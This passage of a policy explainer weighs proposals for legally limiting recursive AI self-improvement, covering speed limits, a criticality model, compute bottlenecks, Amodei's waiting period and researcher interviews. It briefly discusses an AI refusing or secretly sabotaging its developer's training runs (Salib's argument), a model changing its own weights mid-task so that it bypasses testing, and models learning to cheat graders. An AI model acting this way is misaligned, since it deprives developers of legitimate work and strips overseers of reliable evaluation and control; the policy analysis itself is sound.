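These results are only a guide. The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, done one after another. When coding takes less effort, researchers write programs and run experiments that they would previously have skipped, and the formula leaves these out. The formula may also overstate the gain, because a team that works 1.28 times faster may spend the time it saves waiting for chips. Anthropic warns that doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double the pace of progress. Both shares also change with each new model, so an estimate of *p* from last spring may already be wrong.

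### Has anyone crossed a threshold?

The public evidence on the pace of progress conflicts. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models started a new, steeper trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In September, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling.

METR's November estimate that the pace had doubled is close to Anthropic's threshold but does not clearly meet it. METR's best guess about the cause would probably meet the plausibility requirement, but the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR also compared the pace with a year earlier, when Claude was already writing much of Anthropic's code. Doubling that pace would more than double the unassisted pace, unless Anthropic had once moved faster without help.

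Two competent groups could therefore examine the same company's records and disagree about whether it had crossed the line, without either making a mistake. A speed limit works because drivers and police agree on the unit of measurement.

### A speed limit as a ban

A limit on gains is attractive because it targets what people fear and leaves most other work alone. Code completion, grid search and an agent that restarts crashed jobs would all remain legal, and so would AlphaEvolve's kernel, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Nobody would have to decide whether a contribution was "major". IFP adds a political advantage: people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on a number. Someone who thinks a tripling is impossible gives up nothing by agreeing to forbid it. Support for a prohibition is still uncertain, even among researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives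 on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who were split on regulatory red lines, though almost all favoured transparency.

A limit on gains takes effect late, however. Under Davidson's main trigger, a laboratory moving at double speed would be 18 months ahead of schedule before it had to stop. Under OpenAI's, a laboratory moving at five times the 2024 pace for four months would already have made 20 months' progress. The law could forbid further work, but the laboratory would still have the models. Anthropic's version could apply earlier because it counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet reached. However, a company has a strong incentive to dispute a forecast that would make its work illegal.

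Because the gain is measured only afterward, it is also hard to say who broke the law. Each employee may have made a harmless improvement, with the acceleration appearing only when someone adds the improvements up. An engineer cannot tell whether a planned experiment is legal from a figure that the company will calculate next year.

That figure would come mostly from the developer. Google DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress to judge whether it has reached its research levels, reasoning that no outsider is likely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. This is a reasonable way to collect evidence, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest version, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The critique of OpenAI's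 red line points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that had no external evaluators. It adds that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months count as several.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI called for international technical standards, including common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. National governments would decide whether to adopt the standards, and OpenAI said it did not intend them as a licensing scheme. Common definitions would at least stop each company from choosing the baseline that suits it, but they would not solve the attribution problem.

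A limit on pace can also miss a single large jump. Suppose an agent finds an algorithm that makes training eight times as efficient, in a year when chips and ordinary software progress each bring their usual threefold gain. The total gain is 3 × 3 × 8, or 72-fold, just short of the 81-fold in Anthropic's illustration. OpenAI's test would not count the discovery either, because the pace has to last for months. Davidson's rule, however, would require the laboratory to pause.

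Davidson worries more about a jump in what models can contribute to research. If one model makes progress 1.2 times as fast and its successor makes it four times as fast, the laboratory never sees the twofold gain that was meant to serve as a warning. He therefore adds a second trigger, based on perhaps ten research tasks that a new model must attempt by itself. A model that could not do five of them would be very unlikely to speed up progress much. Because the tasks test the model's ability to do research, they can give a warning before any gain appears.

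Other proposals avoid the comparison with a world without AI by measuring models' capabilities. The critique of OpenAI's red line suggests halting development when an independent body finds that a model's 50 percent time horizon, as defined by METR, has passed two months. This horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure would give a clear answer if the test existed, but someone would have to assemble many tasks that each take a skilled person two months, and pay people to do them.

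At the end of November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as the closest available equivalent of a model's IQ, to be combined with other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it might barely change with gains from post-training, such as R1-Zero's on competition mathematics. A limit on perplexity would also apply whether people or agents had built the model, so it would restrict capability, as the Sanders-Casar bill originally did, rather than ban self-improvement.

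## Should a ban target gains in research ability itself?

A limit on perplexity, or on any general measure of capability, does not distinguish improvements that speed up AI research from those that don't, such as better Turkish translation. A model that designs better experiments can help build a successor that designs them better still. A ban could target only gains in research ability and leave developers free to improve everything else.

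Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic progress. They expect such an acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI research could then speed up a great deal while AI improved slowly at messier work.

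### How a gain reproduces itself

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models this feedback. It measures research capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. If agents could reproduce certain published results for $1,000 last year and can do it for $500 now, research capability has risen.

The model compares what a small gain adds to later research with what it takes away. Suppose a better model could make research 10 percent more productive, and six-tenths of that benefit survives the development process. Research then becomes 6 percent more productive. But the developer has also used up some of the easier ideas, which makes further progress, say, 8 percent harder. The quantity *R* is the ratio of the two effects:

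*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is the potential gain (10 percent), *χ* is the fraction of it that survives (0.6) and *σ* is the added difficulty (8 percent), so *R* is 0.75 and the gain shrinks from one cycle to the next. If the developer got better at testing and adopting its models' ideas and so raised *χ* to 0.9, *R* would be about 1.1 and the gain would grow, even though the model was no more capable.

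A simplified sum shows why the threshold for *R* is 1. Suppose an initial gain of 1 percent produces a further gain of *R* percent in the next development cycle, *R* × *R* percent in the one after, and so on. The table gives the running total.

| *R* | After 1 cycle | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.97% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 10% |
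| 1.1 | 2.1% | 7.7% | 18.5% | None: it keeps growing |

If each gain in research ability leads to another half as large, the total is twice the initial gain. If each is 0.9 times the one before, the total is ten times the initial gain, and if the ratio is above 1, the total grows without limit. After one cycle, however, ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 look almost the same, so a developer could cross the threshold without noticing.

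The delay between cycles limits how fast gains can grow. If each improvement takes half a year to improve later research and *R* is 1.1, a gain can grow by at most 10 percent every six months, or 21 percent a year. More chips and staff can push growth towards that limit but not past it. In the basic model, they leave *R* unchanged because they speed up the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that *R* exceeds 1.

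Research also gets harder, which can end a takeoff. As a developer approaches the limits of its current methods, *σ* rises and *R* falls back below 1, until a new method creates more room for improvement. In one illustrative scenario, *R* rises slightly above 1 and drops back below it well before AI reaches broad human-level competence, though the progress made in the meantime remains.

Two other results make *R* = 1 an awkward legal threshold. In a scenario where *R* never reaches 1, feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The assumptions behind that figure are not estimates, but the scenario shows that a loop can matter a great deal without compounding. Companies can also learn from each other. If a 1 percent gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 percent there and 0.4 percent at its rival, each laboratory's own *R* is below 1, but their combined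 *R* is 1.1. A rule that tested each company separately would find no violation.

### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition and try to estimate its terms. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithmic efficiency extra research effort produces, how much capability that efficiency adds, and how much research effort the added capability contributes. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself, because each round of effort yields more effort than went into it.

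They have estimates for the first two. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they assume that research inputs have too, so 1 percent more effort buys about 1 percent more efficiency. That efficiency gain adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points would have to help research as much as at least a 1 percent increase in effort, or about 15 percent per full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to meet that threshold.

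There is almost no direct evidence on the third quantity, so they make a generous estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. If AI now made engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, each point would have raised their productivity by about 9 percent. The true figure is probably lower, partly because the staff's work is only one input to research.

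With these numbers, the loop falls short, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the first quantity, which they call *r*. At 1.9, the threshold drops from 15 percent to about 8 percent, just below the 9 percent estimate. Each point also seems to be worth more than it used to be. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

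*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the loop almost exactly at the threshold. In its model, AI must become able to do more research tasks and must also need less compute to run, so that the same chips support more automated researchers. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If AI can do more tasks but needs as much compute as before, developers spread a fixed supply of AI labour across more tasks.

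Each condition requires a ratio above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because it had the lower ratio in 80 percent of simulations.

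### Is computing power for experiments the bottleneck?

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, which may matter more than either condition. A million automated researchers would achieve little if each had to wait a year to test an idea.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer chips, for instance through better-designed experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops progress however many researchers there are.

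Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, and got opposite results from the same data depending on how they measured computing. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, companies bought much more of it per employee, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. But frontier models also grew, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. When they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate was about zero. On that reading, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion unless ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

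They do not know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the gap is too large to have much confidence in either figure. An error in the assumed ratio would change the elasticity only if the true ratio shifted over the decade.

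The past may also be a poor guide if AI systems become better than people at choosing experiments. Whitfill and Wu's calculation accounts for researchers learning about large models from small ones, but it assumes they do not get better at this. *TasteVal* (2026) tests something close to that skill. A model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed agent codes and runs the experiments. The score is a compute multiplier, so a model with a score of 2 matches the human expert baseline in half the time on the same hardware. Frontier models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

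If that skill carries over to frontier research, a better experimenter partly makes up for a shortage of chips. A small test in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) offers some support for this. Researchers reran eight projects with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on much more powerful chips. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers blamed the agent's experiment design, not a lack of computing power. The test is weak evidence about a laboratory whose experiments fill a data centre.

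If chips are the bottleneck, limiting the computing power available for experiments would slow AI self-improvement, and a ban on gains in research ability would add little. If good experimental judgment can replace chips, research ability is the more important target.

### What the rule would forbid

A rule on research ability might forbid a developer from building or using a model that is much better at AI research than its current one. Existing tests already measure parts of this ability. MLE-bench tests agents on machine-learning engineering, RE-Bench on open-ended experiments, PaperBench on reproducing published papers, and *TasteVal* on experimental judgment. A regulator could combine such tests and compare the cost at which each new model reaches a fixed standard, similar to how *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines research capability.

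The test has to include cost because of Tadepalli's second condition. A model that is no better at research but costs half as much to run gives a laboratory twice as many automated researchers for the same money. But almost any technique that makes a model cheaper for research also makes it cheaper for translation. A test based on cost would therefore forbid general efficiency gains, while a test based only on skill would miss cost, which Tadepalli considers the likelier bottleneck.

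He suggests that a policymaker who wants to slow frontier AI should target efficiency first. In his model, lowering the efficiency ratio by about 6 percent, from 1.07 to 1, rules out an explosion however quickly AI learns new research tasks. But estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so a regulator could not tell whether a company had complied with such a small reduction.

The more strictly the rule treated general improvements, the more developers would have to give up. A lenient version would bar them from training models on machine-learning research problems or records of their own researchers' work, and from building agents specially for running AI experiments. OpenAI would probably have to stop work on its automated research intern. Developers could still make models better at languages, medicine or law.

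A strict ban would cover any model that scored much higher on the tests of research ability, however it was trained. Developers would then have to hold back most improvements in coding and long-horizon work, which customers pay for, including improvements to the coding agents that AI companies sell to software firms. They would also have to hold back improvements from methods like DeepSeek's reinforcement learning if better reasoning also made a model a better researcher.

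### Research ability comes with general skill

The lenient version probably would not work, because research ability depends on general skills. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that a model that is very good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Seventeen of the 25 participants described a path in which AI systems gradually take on more programming and then become able to do research.

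In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked a general-purpose AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after one prompt with no real detail on how to proceed. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried various changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, and Conitzer does not claim that the system had new research ideas, but it carried out many of the necessary steps using skills it already had.

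A developer could train a model to refuse requests of this kind, as developers do for some cyberattacks. That would stop customers but not the company's own staff, who could use a version without the restriction. Half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected laboratories to keep their most research-capable models for internal use, often because they thought using the models for research would be worth more than selling access. A rule would have to cover those models, which tests before public release would miss.

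Developers can give a model extra research training without making it much better at translation, and a ban could forbid that training. But they probably cannot make a model much better at programming, mathematics and long projects without also improving its research ability. If specialised training accounts for most of the gain in research ability, banning that training alone would slow the self-improvement loop considerably. If general improvement accounts for most of it, only a ban on all gains in research ability would work, and it would amount to a limit on general capability.

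### Measuring *R*

Nobody can yet measure *R*, which is an obstacle for lawmakers who might prefer to regulate it directly instead of testing individual skills. No direct estimates exist for the potential gain or the rising difficulty of research, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses values that illustrate different outcomes.

Measuring *R* would also take time. A regulator would need to compare several development cycles to see whether gains were growing or shrinking, because, as the table shows, values of 0.9 and 1.1 give similar results at first. Five half-year cycles would take two and a half years, during which a loop above 1 would keep compounding. *R* may also change in the meantime, as agents take over more work or the easy improvements run out, so a company could truthfully report last year's value after crossing the threshold.

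Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power laboratories spend running AI for their own research. They suggest that laboratories publish this figure, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. To learn whether chips or researchers are the bottleneck, a laboratory could randomly give some teams more of one or the other. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Such answers may be unreliable, since participants in METR's trial of coding tools misjudged their own speed.

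## Does building a successor model count as self-improvement?

*R* measures gains that pass from one model to the next. Several of the proposed bans, however, would stop a system only from improving "itself", so they may not cover a successor model, meaning a later model that an earlier one helped to build.

### Itself, a successor, a sibling or a rival's model

Suppose a laboratory has a model, A, that is good at AI research. A can change its own weights, for instance by writing training examples and starting a run that fine-tunes A on them. It can also help train B, a larger model that will replace it, or filter the training data for C, a smaller and cheaper model that the laboratory sells alongside it. And A can improve another company's model, as Gemini did when Klarna used AlphaEvolve to speed up Klarna's model training.

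In everyday speech, a model improves itself only when it changes its own weights, but even that case is unclear. When A fine-tunes itself, it produces a new file of weights, and the laboratory usually keeps the old one, so A has arguably trained a successor. Improving A is also not always the most important change, because a better C might speed up research more than a better A if C is cheap enough for the laboratory to run in large numbers.

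The usual description of the danger applies whether a model improves itself or builds a successor. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a compounding loop in which each generation of AI designs the next, and Good's machine also designed other machines. If A trains B and B trains D, the gains can compound even though no model has improved itself. A model that fine-tunes itself once to write better Turkish has improved itself without starting a loop. In the criticality model, two rival laboratories that learn from each other can have compounding gains when neither would alone.

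Whether a model changes itself or builds a successor does matter for oversight. Training B takes a large run that shows up in the chip schedule, and evaluators normally test B before anyone relies on it. If A changed its own weights partway through a task, it might bypass both checks, and the laboratory's test results would describe A as it was before the change. That is a good reason for stricter rules on models that alter themselves in use, but not for excluding successors from the definition of self-improvement.

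A drafter who accepts that the risk comes from the loop could drop "itself" and restrict the use of AI to make any frontier model more capable, whoever owns it. This rule would presumably not cover Klarna's model, which is not at the frontier. But it would not cover C either, and a laboratory could use a better C to build B. The rule would therefore also have to cover models that do a large share of frontier research.

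### Why an AI might not want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Discussions of AI risk usually assume the opposite, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The standard case for fearing advanced AI is that a highly capable system could have any goal, almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and nobody knows how to make it share its creator's goals. Salib argues that all of this applies equally when the creator is an AI.

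His example is an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware that the first AI runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the goal rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the stronger successor competes with the first AI for the same metal.

The AI could avoid creating a rival by retraining itself, so that only one system exists. Salib thinks this fails too, because a network often learns a goal that correlated with reward during training instead of the goal its trainers intended. For example, the original AI may have learned to value bending metal into paper clips. Retraining might reward casting them, which is faster, and the improved system would then value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the original AI would consider it a failure. Salib sets aside whether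 the retrained system is still the same individual, because the AI's concern is whether its goals survive.

Whether an AI would act on this depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and making a more capable system share its goals. Salib expects recognising the risk to come first and sharing goals to come last. In that case, an AI would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment, and he predicts that progress would stall for a time near human level if AIs made the decision. In three of the six possible orders, however, the AI solves alignment early enough to improve without pausing. He also argues that AIs could agree to hold back more easily than people can.

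Salib's argument is about what an AI would choose, but at present companies decide whether to build successor models. Anthropic's engineers ask Claude to write training code, and it does. An AI's reluctance would slow this work only if the AI refused or secretly did it badly, and an AI that sabotaged its developer's training runs would itself be a serious danger. The argument also assumes that the AI has goals it wants to preserve, which may not be true of every capable system.

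Salib still supports careful regulation, but he wants it to focus on likelier dangers. On his view, a ban on models that improve themselves "on their own", which is one reading of Khanna's summary, would address an unlikely case. Such a ban would still allow a company to order its models to build a successor.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

European law already requires a way to tell a modified model from a new one, because the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and many companies modify models that others built. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. The Commission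 called the one-third threshold indicative and gave fallback figures for companies that cannot find out how much computing power the original took.

The Commission treats the original developer differently, counting whatever the developer does to its own model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so the guidelines would class the two as the same model, despite R1-Zero's large improvement in mathematics.

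The one-third rule works reasonably well for deciding which company must write the documentation, but it would be a poor way to identify successors under a ban. AI research can reduce the computing an improvement needs, so the more an AI contributed to the improvement, the less likely the result would be to count as a new model. Suppose a modification takes half as much computing as the original training run, which puts it over the threshold. If an AI system then finds a way to make the same modification with a quarter of that computing, the modification takes only an eighth as much as the original run and falls below the threshold.

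If a ban covers both changed models and successors, officials don't have to tell them apart. They do under a rule that applies for a fixed time after a company trains a new model, because they have to know when that period starts.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, a loop in which humans make no decisions. Amodei wants the law to draw a principled line somewhere between that and ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data.

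Amodei's proposed line is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report. The rule would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt and that only frontier companies would have to comply. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

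A waiting period is easier to apply than most of the other tests because nobody has to measure the AI's contribution. During the wait, the new model may not complete even one line of code for capability research, while older models may do everything they did before. The restriction applies whether the new model would be helping to build a successor, a sibling or another company's frontier model.

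If a laboratory sold its new model during the wait, a rival could immediately use it for research. A law would therefore have to bind customers as well, or delay the sale.

After the 90-day wait, a model could start designing and training its successor with no human involvement, a closed loop that Amodei himself calls dangerous and ill-advised for any company. He may be relying on people to use the 90 days to learn whether the model is safe to use for research, but they would not be required to reach a conclusion.

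Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and says the company may lengthen the period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait.

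The exemption gives safety researchers a head start with the best tool available, but it is hard to say where safety work ends. Suppose the new model finds and fixes a grading program that passes some broken code. The next model will be less likely to learn to cheat, and it will probably also be a better programmer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's critique, objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but according to the critique he does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the model. A law could require companies to keep those logs.

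### What a 90-day wait would do

Suppose a laboratory takes 60 days to build each new model with the help of the previous one, so it produces about six generations a year. If all research stopped for 90 days after each model, each generation would take 150 days and the laboratory would produce about two and a half a year.

But research would not stop, because the laboratory could keep using older models. Suppose each model does research at four-fifths the speed of the next one. When the laboratory finishes model B, its predecessor A still has about 12 days of its own wait left. Until that wait ends, the laboratory uses the model before A, at 64 percent of B's speed, and completes what B could do in 8 days. It then uses A for 65 days at 80 percent of B's speed and completes the other 52 days' worth. The cycle takes about 78 days, so the wait delays each generation by fewer than 18 days.

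If each model works at half the speed of the next, A completes 45 days' worth of research during B's wait and B does the remaining 15 afterwards, so the cycle takes 105 days.

| Case | Days per generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 60 | 6.1 |
| 90-day wait, older models work at four-fifths speed | 78 | 4.7 |
| 90-day wait, older models work at half speed | 105 | 3.5 |
| 90-day wait, all research stops | 150 | 2.4 |

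A waiting period therefore has more effect when models improve in large jumps, which is when people most need time to study them. The example leaves out chip shortages and the time training takes no matter how good the researchers are. If those limits mattered more than research speed, the wait would change even less.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a more detailed model of how AI research might accelerate. Using this model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. As in the example, they explain that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Writing for the project, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace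 the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

These estimates are not independent, since both come from the project's modelling. Lifland says his figures are medians of very wide distributions. He also generously assumed that the wait applied to every small improvement. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, as Amodei proposes, the delay would be shorter.

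Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

### Howard's rule for the leading laboratory

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier AI research, and that everyone else should have access to it. Howard reasoned that the frontier then could not advance, by definition, and that power would not concentrate in one company. Amodei's waiting period does not address concentration, because once it ends each laboratory can use its best model for research even if no one else has access.

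Howard's conclusion about the frontier does not follow. A rival that uses the top model for its own research might build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The rival would then have to stop using its new model, but the former leader could start using it. The laboratories could keep overtaking each other, and whichever one was leading could still use its own second-best model.

The rule also needs a ranking that everyone accepts. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Google's claim that its Gemini 4 Neon model ranks first on an index of coding agents, but another company's model might be better at research. A public ranking would also miss unreleased models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, so its best model may not be ranked.

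Howard argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should start by not using that model itself. He was not proposing legislation, and he opposes slowing self-improvement. He would rather open it up to as many people as possible.

### Too short, or the wrong rule

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day wait is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, so six waits would gain 84 days. That estimate is generous because it also assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long. Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors do, whereas he thinks it should stop regardless of what they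 do.

Other critics accept the method but want much more of it. Lifland calls waiting periods promising and recommends longer ones, and an immediate pause in capability research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says Amodei's policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, praises the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported did none of what Amodei describes.

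Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects to the proposal itself. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, and that regulating companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules. The Tech Trenches critique makes the related point that Anthropic can easily afford testing, evaluators and a long wait after its stock-market listing, while a laboratory trying to catch up would bear the same costs with far less money.

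In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith questions whether slowing AI to prevent runaway self-improvement is the right debate. He reviews several arguments, including the writer Ramez Naam's claim that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each further gain will yield less. If Naam is right, a waiting period would delay companies and prevent very little.

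The other common objection is that American limits might give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy and learn from American work. It concludes that restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Gould and Bostock's four-month delay for a 60-day wait is consistent with that, since it is shorter than the lead even if China does not slow down. Lifland wants a slowdown longer than the lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary.

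## What stops a developer from crossing the line in small steps?

Amodei's waiting period would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A laboratory could avoid it by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Any rule applied one step at a time is vulnerable to this kind of salami-slicing, in which a developer splits a forbidden step into many small permitted ones.

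### Gradual change and real differences

Suppose a laboratory lets an agent restart crashed training jobs. Later the agent may also adjust the jobs' settings, then choose which jobs to run, then decide which results go into the next model. Even if each addition is harmless, the last arrangement may not be as harmless as the first. Concluding that it must be follows the same reasoning as the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap.

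Two things can be clearly different even when the boundary between them is fuzzy. People don't suddenly become fit to vote when they turn 18, and a voting age of 17 or 19 would also be defensible, but a voting age of four would not be, because toddlers differ so much from adults. In the same way, a hyperparameter search is clearly different from a system that trains its own successors unaided.

Some of the small steps may also not be harmless. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a gradual rise in *R* can cross a boundary. Raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.55 barely changes the final size of an initial gain in research ability. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final size, and raising it to 1 removes the limit on growth. Since nobody can yet measure *R*, a laboratory would not know which of these steps it was taking.

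### Ten changes of 7 percent

Suppose a law forbids any single change that makes AI research more than 10 percent faster. In one year a laboratory makes ten changes, such as letting agents repair crashed jobs and automating the plotting of results, and each speeds up research by 7 percent. The gains multiply, so research is 1.40 times as fast after the fifth change and 1.97 times as fast after the tenth, although none of the changes broke the law.

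Real gains would not multiply so neatly, because if two changes both shorten the wait for code review, the second has less time left to save. But a laboratory can make far more than ten changes in a year, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. Most progress in training efficiency already comes from small improvements, so a ban on large steps would stop rare breakthroughs but still allow most progress.

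### What researchers think of red lines

In a March 2026 study, Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether red lines could work, defining a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

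Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One frontier researcher objected to the idea that somebody will one day try self-improvement and get it working, and expected it to be "much more gradual".

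Field and colleagues write that 20 of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 in the study's chart who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, which may explain part of the difference.

The participants were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. One was a forecasting researcher's worry, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that making a line more concrete moves it further from the risk. For example, a regulator could forbid any model that scores above 80 percent on a test of machine-learning engineering. The rule would be clear, but a model could score above 80 percent without speeding up research much, or score lower and still speed it up greatly. Another problem was deciding what counts as self-improvement,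 since a loose definition could include a compiler optimisation, an automatic step that makes a program run faster.

Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a line would apply too early and block useful work, or too late to be of use. One frontier researcher suggested that automated AI research might arrive and not matter much, in which case banning it would have done harm.

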